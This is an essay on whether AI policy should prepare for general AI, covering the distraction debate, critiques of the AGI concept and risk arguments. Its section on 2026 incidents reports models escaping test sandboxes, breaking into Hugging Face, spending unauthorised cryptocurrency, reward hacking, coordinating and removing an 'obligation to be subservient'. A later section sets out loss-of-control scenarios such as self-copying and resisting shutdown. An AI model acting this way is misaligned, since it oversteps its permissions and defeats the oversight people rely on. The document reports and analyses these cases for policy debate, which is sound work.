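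A forum post called *AGI Hype* compares how policies aimed at narrow AI and policies aimed at AGI would affect companies, depending on whether AGI arrives. If it arrives, present business models may stop making sense, so the consequences for the industry are unclear under either policy. If it does not arrive, rules for narrow AI would restrict what companies actually sell, while rules for AGI would leave them almost free. A company that cares only about profit should therefore want governments to concentrate on AGI. This argument holds only if rules for AGI put no real burden on existing products. A rule that made developers test every large model before release would cost them money next year, whether or not AGI ever arrived.

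A claim can be true even if someone benefits from it. The post concedes that nobody can present evidence about the intentions of senior people in the industry, and one commenter asked whether the policies it favours would still be good if AGI were near. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer argues that politicians who accept that AI will soon transform the economy have already let the industry set the terms of debate, and he criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for doing so. But he grants that such deference "would make sense if the premise had merit". Whether attention to general AI is a distraction or a sensible precaution therefore depends on how likely general AI is, which cannot be determined from companies' interests.

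Companies can also benefit from doubt about superintelligence, as Seth Baum argued in a 2018 paper that his organisation, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, describes in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*. Baum thought that most of this doubt was honest, but that companies could have a strong motive to encourage it, because people see no need to regulate a danger they consider imaginary. Tobacco companies had similarly encouraged doubt that smoking causes cancer.

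The evidence to the Lords shows signs of this. Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's former firm, warned the committee against letting "speculative claims of AI risk" create a cartel that the government protects from competition. The committee reported that several stakeholders saw existential risk as a distraction from more immediate risks, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of the two it cited. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, also said that current problems deserved full attention. These people had money or jobs at stake, as did the executives who signed the statement on extinction. An official should probably discount what both groups say and look for evidence from other sources.

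The industry's lobbying fits part of Mulgan's account. He counts around 3,500 lobbyists working on AI in Washington and puts the industry's federal lobbying budget at more than $40 million for the first half of 2026. The clearest case of resistance to a safety bill came in California in 2024. The legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although Sam Altman of OpenAI had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

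So at least one company warned of catastrophe and then fought a bill meant to prevent it, which is what Mulgan means by a feint. But if the warnings were meant to postpone regulation, they backfired, because they helped to produce a bill that the companies had to work to defeat. Swoboda and colleagues report that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, partly because it could burden the state's AI companies and partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive. The second reason, which is close to the distraction claim, helped the companies in this case.

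### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues tried to turn the claim into a checkable argument. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects, and anything with those effects distracts from the harm that AI does today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. The table summarizes their answers.

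| Supposed effect of the talk | Does it exist? | Did the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes; funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown |
| Executives dominate debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly; academics and civil society also speak | More likely their existing power and money did | It could, but companies do this in most industries |
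| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Little evidence | Doubtful | Somewhat, if they also play down current harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Recent laws suggest otherwise | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

On the last row, they note that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems the same year he vetoed SB 1047, and that Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also doubt that the conclusion follows from the effects, because attention is not always fixed and a large risk can lead people to notice smaller ones. They conclude that the claim is "largely unsupported", but allow that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that effort wasted.

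The lack of causal evidence is a serious problem for the distraction claim, because nearly everything that critics attribute to talk of AGI has another plausible cause. Companies have always lobbied against regulation, and legislatures were slow to deal with earlier technologies that nobody saw as a threat to human survival.

Their case also has gaps. The four effects leave out research funding and researchers' attention, which were Crawford and Calo's original concern. A critic also doesn't need all four effects, since one that diverted attention would be enough. Their main evidence that companies do not steer debate towards the future is weak. They cite Google's apology for biased images and a complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company can keep its staff quiet and still talk publicly about the distant future. Risto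 Uuk, one of the authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but critics who object to testimony from people with a stake in the issue will notice it.

The broad claim that talk of general AI draws effort away from present harms therefore lacks the causal evidence it needs. But a particular decision about general AI can displace a remedy for a present harm when both compete for something fixed, such as a place on a committee's timetable or a seat at a hearing, or when officials accept a rule for future models in place of a rule for existing ones. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that laws that burden companies only after some future ability appears could in principle distract from present harms. A critic would have to show that this happened in each case. For the law on arrests, the critic would need evidence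 that a committee dropped it to make room for a bill on superintelligence, or that a minister said the superintelligence bill made it unnecessary.

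## The view that general intelligence in machines is a confused idea

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, does not accept that general AI may one day exist, a possibility that critics worried about committee time and research money can accept. In the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he calls it an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". If Mueller is right, governments have no definite possibility to plan for.

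### Mueller's three fallacies

Mueller first made the argument in a white paper in May 2024. The Internet Governance Project (2024), his research group, introduced it as the first systematic evaluation of the logic behind fears of AGI. The paper identifies three connected fallacies: believing that a machine could have general intelligence like a person's, reading human motives into machines, and assuming that superior calculation brings power.

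Mueller argues that no threshold separates narrow AI from general AI. Engineers can widen what a system does, but it never changes from a tool for certain jobs into a mind for any job. Mueller also argues that self-training, which some people expect to produce general AI, needs a clear criterion of success. Go programs could improve by playing against themselves because the rules determine who has won, which let the programs work out which moves to keep. But no rule determines who has raised a child well or settled a border dispute fairly, so a machine practising those things alone would have no way to measure whether it was improving.

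This fits METR's findings about where progress has been fastest, but the argument does not show that machines cannot become broadly capable. Predicting the next word is also a clear criterion, yet language models gain many other abilities by learning to do it. Developers also train models on work that has no clear criterion, by having people or other models grade the answers. Those grades are imperfect, and a model can learn to earn good ones without doing the work well. The lack of a clear criterion therefore does not stop developers from building broadly capable systems, but it is a reason to worry about how those systems will behave.

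Mueller thinks people who fear a hostile machine attribute to it desires that only living things have, such as a wish to survive. A machine has the objective that its developers set, though it may pursue that objective in a way they did not intend. Mueller gives the example of a program that was supposed to win a boat race but kept circling to collect the same targets for points and never finished. He regards such cases as ordinary engineering faults, which people notice and correct.

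He also objects that stories of doom treat intelligence as if it were physical power. A machine that planned better than any military commander would still need electricity, equipment, and people or robots to carry out the plan.

Mueller concludes that governments should regulate AI sector by sector rather than pass a general AI law. For example, a medical regulator would decide what evidence a diagnostic program needs, and a transport regulator would do the same for driverless cars. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) goes further and rejects "AI" as a useful name for what governments are trying to govern. He sees only a worldwide combination of computing devices, networks, data and software.

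### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

In a 2024 essay in *Science*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed another objection, which is that intelligence in people and animals is adapted to a niche, meaning the particular problems that a creature's body and surroundings present. Bats, for example, navigate by echo much better than people do, but they can't plan a wedding. If this view is right, there may be no single scale of intelligence on which a machine could surpass everyone.

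Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta, rejects the concept more bluntly. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that Meta disliked the term AGI because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". In December he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, his main example was chess. He argued that people are terrible at it because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play, which computers do easily, while robots still cannot do what any cat can.

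Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models both come close to that. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

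In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors answered at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They doubt that brains could learn everything computable, and they think it would matter little if brains could. In their view, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. People's intelligence feels general to them because they cannot perceive their blind spots.

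Each side seems right about the range of problems it has in mind. People are very narrow compared with everything a computer could in principle be asked to do, but very broad across the problems that come up in medicine, law, business and war, which are the ones governments deal with.

The paper's proposal also weakens its relevance to policy. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. Anyone worried about a machine that equals people has at least as much reason to worry about this one. LeCun is not worried, but for a separate reason. He told the podcast that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. He also thinks that today's language models will not lead to such a system. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that he had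 suggested they are not intelligent at all, because real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with a piece of mathematics, the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Suppose two methods, *a* and *b*, are each searching for the best value of some function *f*, and each may try *m* different points. Let *d* be the list of values that a method finds. If the possible points and values are finite in number, then

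Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where the sum runs over every possible function *f*. Whatever one method gains on some functions, it loses on others. Averaged over all of them, no method does better than any other, including blind guessing.

A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose a forecaster sees whether two days were wet or dry and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences of three days. Every rule, including "tomorrow will be like today" and "tomorrow will be different", is right for four of them, because each pair of opening days has one wet continuation and one dry one.

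Now suppose the weather in this place never changes more than once in three days. This rules out wet-dry-wet and dry-wet-dry, leaving six sequences. "Tomorrow will be like today" is still right for four of the six, but "tomorrow will be different" is now right for only two. The first rule is better here because two of the four sequences where it fails never occur.

Real problems are like the second case. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible function, and almost all of those are patternless, like a photograph in which every dot has a random colour. The problems people care about share many regularities. Objects stay where someone put them, causes come before effects, and sentences follow a grammar. A method that exploits these regularities can outperform others on a huge range of useful problems while doing worse on noise that nobody needs to predict. The theorem does not rule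 out a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. It does count against a machine that is best at everything computable, and Goldfeder and colleagues aim it mainly at definitions with that scope.

They also argue, more practically, that a system with limited resources usually does better if it concentrates on one task, and that training on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each. They doubt that one AI would be the best at both folding proteins and folding laundry. But they accept that a combined system could match the specialists if it sent each task to a part specialised for it, and they note that some large models already work roughly this way. A hospital or ministry that bought such a system would be buying one product that did both jobs.

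### Complaints about the word

Critics of AGI also object that people use the term to mean whatever suits them. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call it a "vague signifier" that lets executives avoid accountability while they collect private and public money. They report that Mark Zuckerberg said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition". They think the idea has nonetheless had large effects on policy, and give two examples: the Stargate programme of investment in data centres, which President Trump announced in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI rules that the House of Representatives had passed. (The Senate later removed the ban.)

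Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who also works at Georgia Tech, thinks that the stories people tell about AGI contradict themselves. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) gives the example of a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. The book describes AI as both a source of order and a destabilising force, and predicts both that leaders will be unable to trust their intelligence reports and that machines will kill with little uncertainty. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, and Lindsay thinks this is why talk of AGI can support any conclusion. This is a good criticism of the book, but it doesn't prove that the concept is incoherent, since people can make contradictory forecasts about something well defined, such as next year's election. Lindsay himself defines AGI as one system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, which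 is clear enough for him to put its chance of appearing by 2041 at about zero.

The most detailed complaint is *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), by sixteen researchers in universities, companies and nonprofits. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They think the traps exist even without talk of AGI, but that such talk makes each of them worse.

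| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal |
| Supercharging bad science | Researchers make claims too vague for an experiment to refute |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Political and social choices pass for technical ones |
| Goal lottery | Incentives or luck decide which goal people adopt, whatever its merits |
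| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected communities and other disciplines have no part in setting goals |

As an example of bad science, they cite researchers who took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether it resembled the human faculty. They recommend a variety of more specific goals and a larger say for the people the technology affects. They also consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. They concede that some researchers have made real progress on this and that they cannot rule out its success. But they think that AGI appeals to people because it gives the whole field one grand aim, which conflicts with having many specific ones, and that the term is now too hyped to be useful.

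Eryk Salvaggio, one of the sixteen, extended this argument to government in Tech Policy Press, where he called AGI a thought exercise that distracts policymakers from better-defined goals. The paper doesn't give enough support for that extension. Researchers can decide that AGI is a poor goal for their field, but several of the richest companies in the world are pursuing it anyway. Governments have to respond to what those companies may build, whether or not the goal is wise.

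### What follows from a vague boundary

Mueller may well be right that no threshold separates narrow AI from general AI, but a property can have a vague boundary and still be real. No exact amount of alcohol makes a driver drunk, yet drunk drivers kill people. Legislatures set a somewhat arbitrary limit, which works fairly well. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves give better examples. They point out that scholars disagree deeply about what privacy and fairness mean, and report an argument that the disagreement over privacy is healthy because it lets the idea adapt to new technology. Courts and regulators use both ideas all the time. *The wicked nature of AGI* (2025) similarly calls AGI a "wicked problem", a term from planning theory for problems that have no definitive formulation, and still treats it as a problem of governance.

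Some of the alleged confusion is only about the label. Hassabis defines general AI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Goldfeder and colleagues object that human abilities are not truly general and that the definition leaves out physical tasks. It is still clear what kind of system the definition describes, and a government that called it "human-range AI" instead would face the same decisions.

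The absence of a threshold also makes it harder to dismiss existing systems. Hanna and Bender describe ChatGPT as proficient at one thing, predicting words. Its developers trained it to do that, but the training objective is a poor guide to what people can do with the system. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and people don't consider human intelligence narrow for that reason. If generality comes in degrees, as researchers who try to score it assume, then a model that writes software, drafts contracts and answers medical questions already has a good deal of it. Mueller cannot consistently deny that a threshold exists and reassure people that current systems are safely below it.

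The critics are right that a law applying to "AGI" without defining it would leave companies guessing whether it covered them. Drafters should name specific abilities and ways to test for them.

### The incidents of 2026

Mueller's view of misbehaving machines is easier to test than his view of generality, because AI companies have since published many cases. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a primary cause and illustrates it with the same boat race that Mueller uses. The models were trying to cheat on a test. They also rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93 per cent came from a set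 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many of the models already had the answer they needed but continued because they misunderstood how OpenAI would mark it.

So Mueller was largely right about the cause. The models used unintended means to pursue a goal that people had given them. Explaining what they did doesn't require supposing that they hated Hugging Face or wanted freedom.

His confidence that people notice and correct such faults has held up less well. An OpenAI team saw early signs in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how important those signs were. The break-in followed within days. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company had listed 19 incidents by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model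 spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. In another, a model took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its access, and the automated grader did not consistently flag this. A model can be rewarded for a fault that the grader misses, which makes the fault more likely to happen again.

Anthropic also had four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been wrongly told that they had no internet connection. Anthropic at first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller investigation, it also blamed the models for recklessness and a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. Its checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. In its simulation of the worst case, the model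 involved took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

Misaligned behaviour therefore matters outside the laboratory, because the models entered other people's systems while the companies were testing them. Some cases also occurred when researchers were not trying to provoke bad behaviour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* excludes evaluations designed for that purpose and still includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's own reports on three models. METR adds that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

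The incidents also bear on Mueller's point about physical power. These models did damage without a body or unlimited abilities. They acted through computer networks, which now connect to much of what people own and depend on.

But the incidents do not show that general AI has arrived or that any model has a will of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's case was more troubling on coordination, because models that should have worked separately shared discoveries and divided up the work, and some drifted from their own tasks to gathering access for the group. Others refused to take part. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". Mueller's warning about human motives applies to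 this sort of evidence, because readers may take the phrase as a sign that the agent wanted freedom.

The incidents are also weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards that protect its customers, and it found that its usual ChatGPT set-up could make such attacks more than 100 times less likely. Its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. This supports Mueller's belief that engineers can correct such faults, provided that someone makes them look for them.

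His proposal to regulate sector by sector fits these cases badly. The models went wrong during their developers' tests, not while practising medicine or driving cars, and the places they affected included a software company, a government statistics site and a German wiki. No single sector's regulator would have been responsible for all of these, or for the tests. In a statement about the wiki case, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) found no American law that required OpenAI to disclose the case. The European Union's AI Act, however, regulates general-purpose models directly. It requires developers of those that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most serious. The European Commission confirmed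 that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when.

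## The view that governments should prepare for general AI before it exists

The European Union could require OpenAI to report the wiki incident because legislators had written the rule before the models involved existed. Many AI safety researchers want governments to do something similar for general AI and decide, before any company builds such a system, who may inspect it and who could stop it. They argue that the possible loss is enormous, that institutions and safety methods take years to develop, that people may be unable to correct a mistake afterwards, and that choices made now may limit later ones. A person can accept some of these reasons without the others. For example, someone who finds extinction far-fetched may still think that a competent inspectorate takes ten years to build.

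### The size of the possible loss

The philosopher Huw Price and Matthew Connelly answered *Nature*'s editorial against talk of an AI doomsday in a letter to the journal, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (2023). Price made the case at length in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thought people neglected this principle because it had no slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", so he offered his title as one.

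Price did not take a side on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. He objected that the editors, who could not have had the expertise to be sure, had dismissed the fears of leading researchers as "fearmongering narratives". He also saw no reason to choose between present and future risks. The editors had suggested that the warnings served technology companies, and Price replied that people who bring unwelcome warnings should expect attacks on their motives, especially from those with something to lose.

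His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had foreseen the danger and spent hours the day before the launch arguing for a delay. One NASA official said he was "appalled", another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management told the inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

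A disaster that could kill eight billion people calls for a stricter standard than one that could kill seven, and Price suggests using the standard for commercial aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, so three serious accidents a year would be roughly one for every 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. At that risk, the expected loss would still be 800 lives (8 billion ÷ 10 million).

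Stuart Russell would set an even stricter limit. According to the journalist Tanit Koch, Russell compares AI with nuclear power, where people accept a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year. For extinction, he suggests a limit of about 1 in 100 million. Some heads of AI companies put the risk closer to 1 in 10, which is 10 million times Russell's limit.

Price's principle also affects who bears the burden of proof. Criminal courts place it on the prosecution because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. Emergency room doctors, by contrast, accept many false alarms to avoid sending home a patient who is having a heart attack. Price takes both examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas and thinks AI resembles the emergency room, because wrongly dismissing the danger would be far worse than wrongly taking it seriously. People who want to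 dismiss the risk therefore have to show that it is small enough to ignore, even after allowing for the chance that they are mistaken. A sceptic who is 99 per cent sure that AI could never cause extinction still leaves a 1 per cent chance that it could, which is 100,000 times Price's upper bound.

This seems right, but Price's low bar applies only to taking a risk seriously. A government still has to justify each particular measure, just as a doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a blood test but needs much better evidence before operating.

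Critics can also object that we have no statistics on general AI for calculating a probability. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials either, and that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed estimates. Refusing to estimate does not avoid the decision, because doing nothing is one of the options. That is a good reason not to wait for a reliable number. But as Price acknowledges, Boisjoly's team had designed the part whose failure they predicted, while AI researchers are judging a machine that nobody has designed. The researchers' estimates therefore deserve less trust than the engineers' did, whether they are high or low.

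### When preparation pays

The formula from the earthquake example applies here too. Let *r* be the share of the chance of catastrophe that preparation removes and *C* the cost of preparing. Preparation pays if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is $2 billion and *L* is $1,000 billion. If preparation removes a tenth of the chance, *r* is 0.1 and *p* has to be more than 2 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000), or 2 per cent. If preparation removes only a thousandth, *p* would have to be more than 200 per cent, which is impossible.

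| Share of the chance removed (*r*) | Preparation pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 20% |
| 0.001 | No possible value |

On these figures, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent should reject a programme that removes a thousandth of that risk, while someone who puts it at 3 per cent should pay for one that removes a tenth. The case for preparing depends on both the stakes and how well preparation works. A measure that makes a catastrophe more likely has a negative *r* and is never worth funding.

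An advocate of the useless programme could justify it by raising *L*. If the loss were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the programme would be worthwhile whenever *p* was above 0.2 per cent. Philosophers call this weakness of the formula Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a much larger sum tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the sum until even a minute chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet seem a good bet.

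Price accepts that this worry about his principle is reasonable, and thinks any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. But he considers the worry irrelevant to AI at present, because the probabilities people give are "very far from tiny". His evidence is a 2021 survey of people who worked on AI risk, who are not a neutral sample. However, many of the highly cited researchers in Bostrom's survey also saw a substantial chance of a very bad outcome.

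Price's reply deals with *p* but leaves the same problem with *r*. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent might ask for money for a project with one chance in a billion of preventing it, and point to the eight billion lives at stake. An official can reasonably ask how the project would reduce the risk and what would show that it was failing. A second mugger could also cite huge stakes on the other side, by claiming that delaying superintelligence would leave humanity exposed to some disaster that superintelligence would have prevented.

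Bostrom now argues more soberly that delay has a price. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. His model counts only people who are already alive. They have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, an immediate launch increases their life expectancy when

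(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this sort of case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he cautioned that he had left out other important factors and had not analysed the question in terms of minimising existential risk. That is a large omission, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

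The 97 per cent figure also comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom lets safety work reduce the risk over time, waiting often becomes worthwhile, usually for a few years at most. In another version, developers can test the system as they go, and the best plan is to launch soon if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

A society can follow that plan only if it has informative tests and someone able and willing to act on a bad result. So even Bostrom's case for moving fast is a reason to prepare. It counts against a long pause, and he adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, but it gives little reason not to develop better tests in advance.

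### The time that preparation takes

When to start on a problem depends partly on how long the solution will take. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, imagines that astronomers discover a large asteroid due to hit the earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work, because nobody could say how long a defence would take. Russell was replying to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought a better comparison was planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. Companies and governments, he argued, were already putting huge resources into more capable AI.

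The asteroid analogy makes his case look a little stronger than it is. Astronomers would know the asteroid's size, path and arrival date, so engineers would know what they had to deflect. Nobody knows any of the equivalents for general AI, so it is harder to tell whether early work will be useful.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) assume that superintelligence could arrive this century, without arguing that it is likely, and ask what kind of government would cope best. They note that well-considered international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to create. A government that starts late may rush through a bad rule, or finish a good one after circumstances have changed.

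Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors, including Russell, made the same point about speed in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. They wrote that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that "for AI, decades could be too long". They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, and asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wrote that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, though they did not quantify either. They did not know whether technical work could solve the problems in time, so they were uncertain about *r*. They argued that it was worth trying because so few people had worked on many of these problems.

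Estimates of the time left to prepare have shrunk. Russell wrote in an earlier *Scientific American* article that there were "probably decades in which to plan" for superintelligent machines. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) agreed that governments would eventually need protective measures, but argued that there was "still plenty of time" and that officials should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. One of its reasons was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. METR's 2026 findings of rapid progress in the abilities that matter for AI research have badly weakened that reason.

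Bengio has also become more worried about existing models. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and the article gives early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness as examples. The AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) quotes him on the gap between the pace of the technology and people's ability to put effective safeguards in place.

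Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said in June 2026 that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. According to Reed (2026), Irving thinks the AI companies' plans for controlling it might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that they will still work when systems go from human-level to superhuman.

A short lead time makes preparation more urgent but can also make it less effective. If Irving is right, an international body that takes ten years to negotiate would come too late, and governments should concentrate on what they can finish in two years. If general AI is 30 years away, they should start with the slow projects. The argument from lead time therefore supports different measures depending on the forecast, and a government unsure of the date would want some quick measures and some slow ones.

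### Mistakes that nobody could undo

People have made many dangerous technologies safer by studying accidents. Some in the industry seem to expect the same with AI. Russell told NDTV in 2026 that the head of one AI company had privately described a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the best case, because it would make governments regulate. In November, Geoffrey Hinton also warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in an interview (reported in Kennedy 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

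People were still able to respond after Chernobyl, and they reacted so strongly that, by Russell's account, the world added nuclear capacity from 1991 to 2010 at about a tenth of the rate just before the accident. Russell concludes that neglecting safety can also make people lose the benefits of a technology.

Bengio and colleagues fear a failure that would leave people unable to respond. It could begin with ordinary reward hacking. A sufficiently capable system could then protect its goal by copying itself to servers around the world, as computer worms do, or by acquiring money and human allies. It could also exploit security flaws in the computers that run banks, communications and armed forces. Russell adds that a machine could resist being switched off because it had worked out that it could not achieve its objective while off, even if it had no survival instinct.

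Each step is conceivable, but the evidence for the whole sequence is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of loss of control only weakly plausible. It treats this as a reason for more research, because public bodies must divide limited resources among several risks and need to know how much this one deserves. South Korea's AI safety institute currently includes loss of control in its remit, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

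Irreversibility also favours acting early over waiting for better evidence, provided that the early measures are easy to undo. A government can close an inspectorate it turns out not to need and lose only the money, but if it needs one and has not built it, it may never get another chance.

### Early choices and sweeping powers

Some choices are hard to undo even if nothing has gone wrong. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that the research directions, policies and collaborations people develop now could significantly affect the long term. Social scientists call this path dependence. Suppose a tax office lets an AI system decide appeals and dismisses the officials who used to decide them. If the office discovers ten years later that it cannot trust the system, nobody will be left who knows how to do the work. Bengio and colleagues expect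 pressure across the economy to replace people in this way, because organisations that keep paying people to check a machine's decisions may lose to competitors that don't.

Competition among developers can restrict later choices too. Bostrom and colleagues warn that developers in a race may spend less on safety and refuse to wait for tests. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Russell believes the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because their rivals would overtake them and their investors would remove them. If he is right, an agreement would help companies do what they already want, and it would be easier to reach before one of them has a decisive lead.

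But governments can also commit to the wrong policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks governments should take Anthropic's warning about AI seriously, but not let it become an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

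Sweeping state powers are a more serious danger. For example, Bostrom and colleagues propose "conditional stabilization", meaning that some actor should be able to take drastic measures in time if countries were about to fail to prevent a catastrophe. That actor might set up intensive global surveillance, suppress dangerous scientific knowledge or establish a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

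Bostrom and colleagues want these measures only if catastrophe would otherwise follow. They also warn that automated surveillance could let a regime survive without public support, and they want individuals to keep a decent degree of control over their own lives. But they do not say who would decide that the condition had been met. A false alarm could create a power that nobody could later remove, so the argument from irreversibility counts against a singleton as well as reckless AI.

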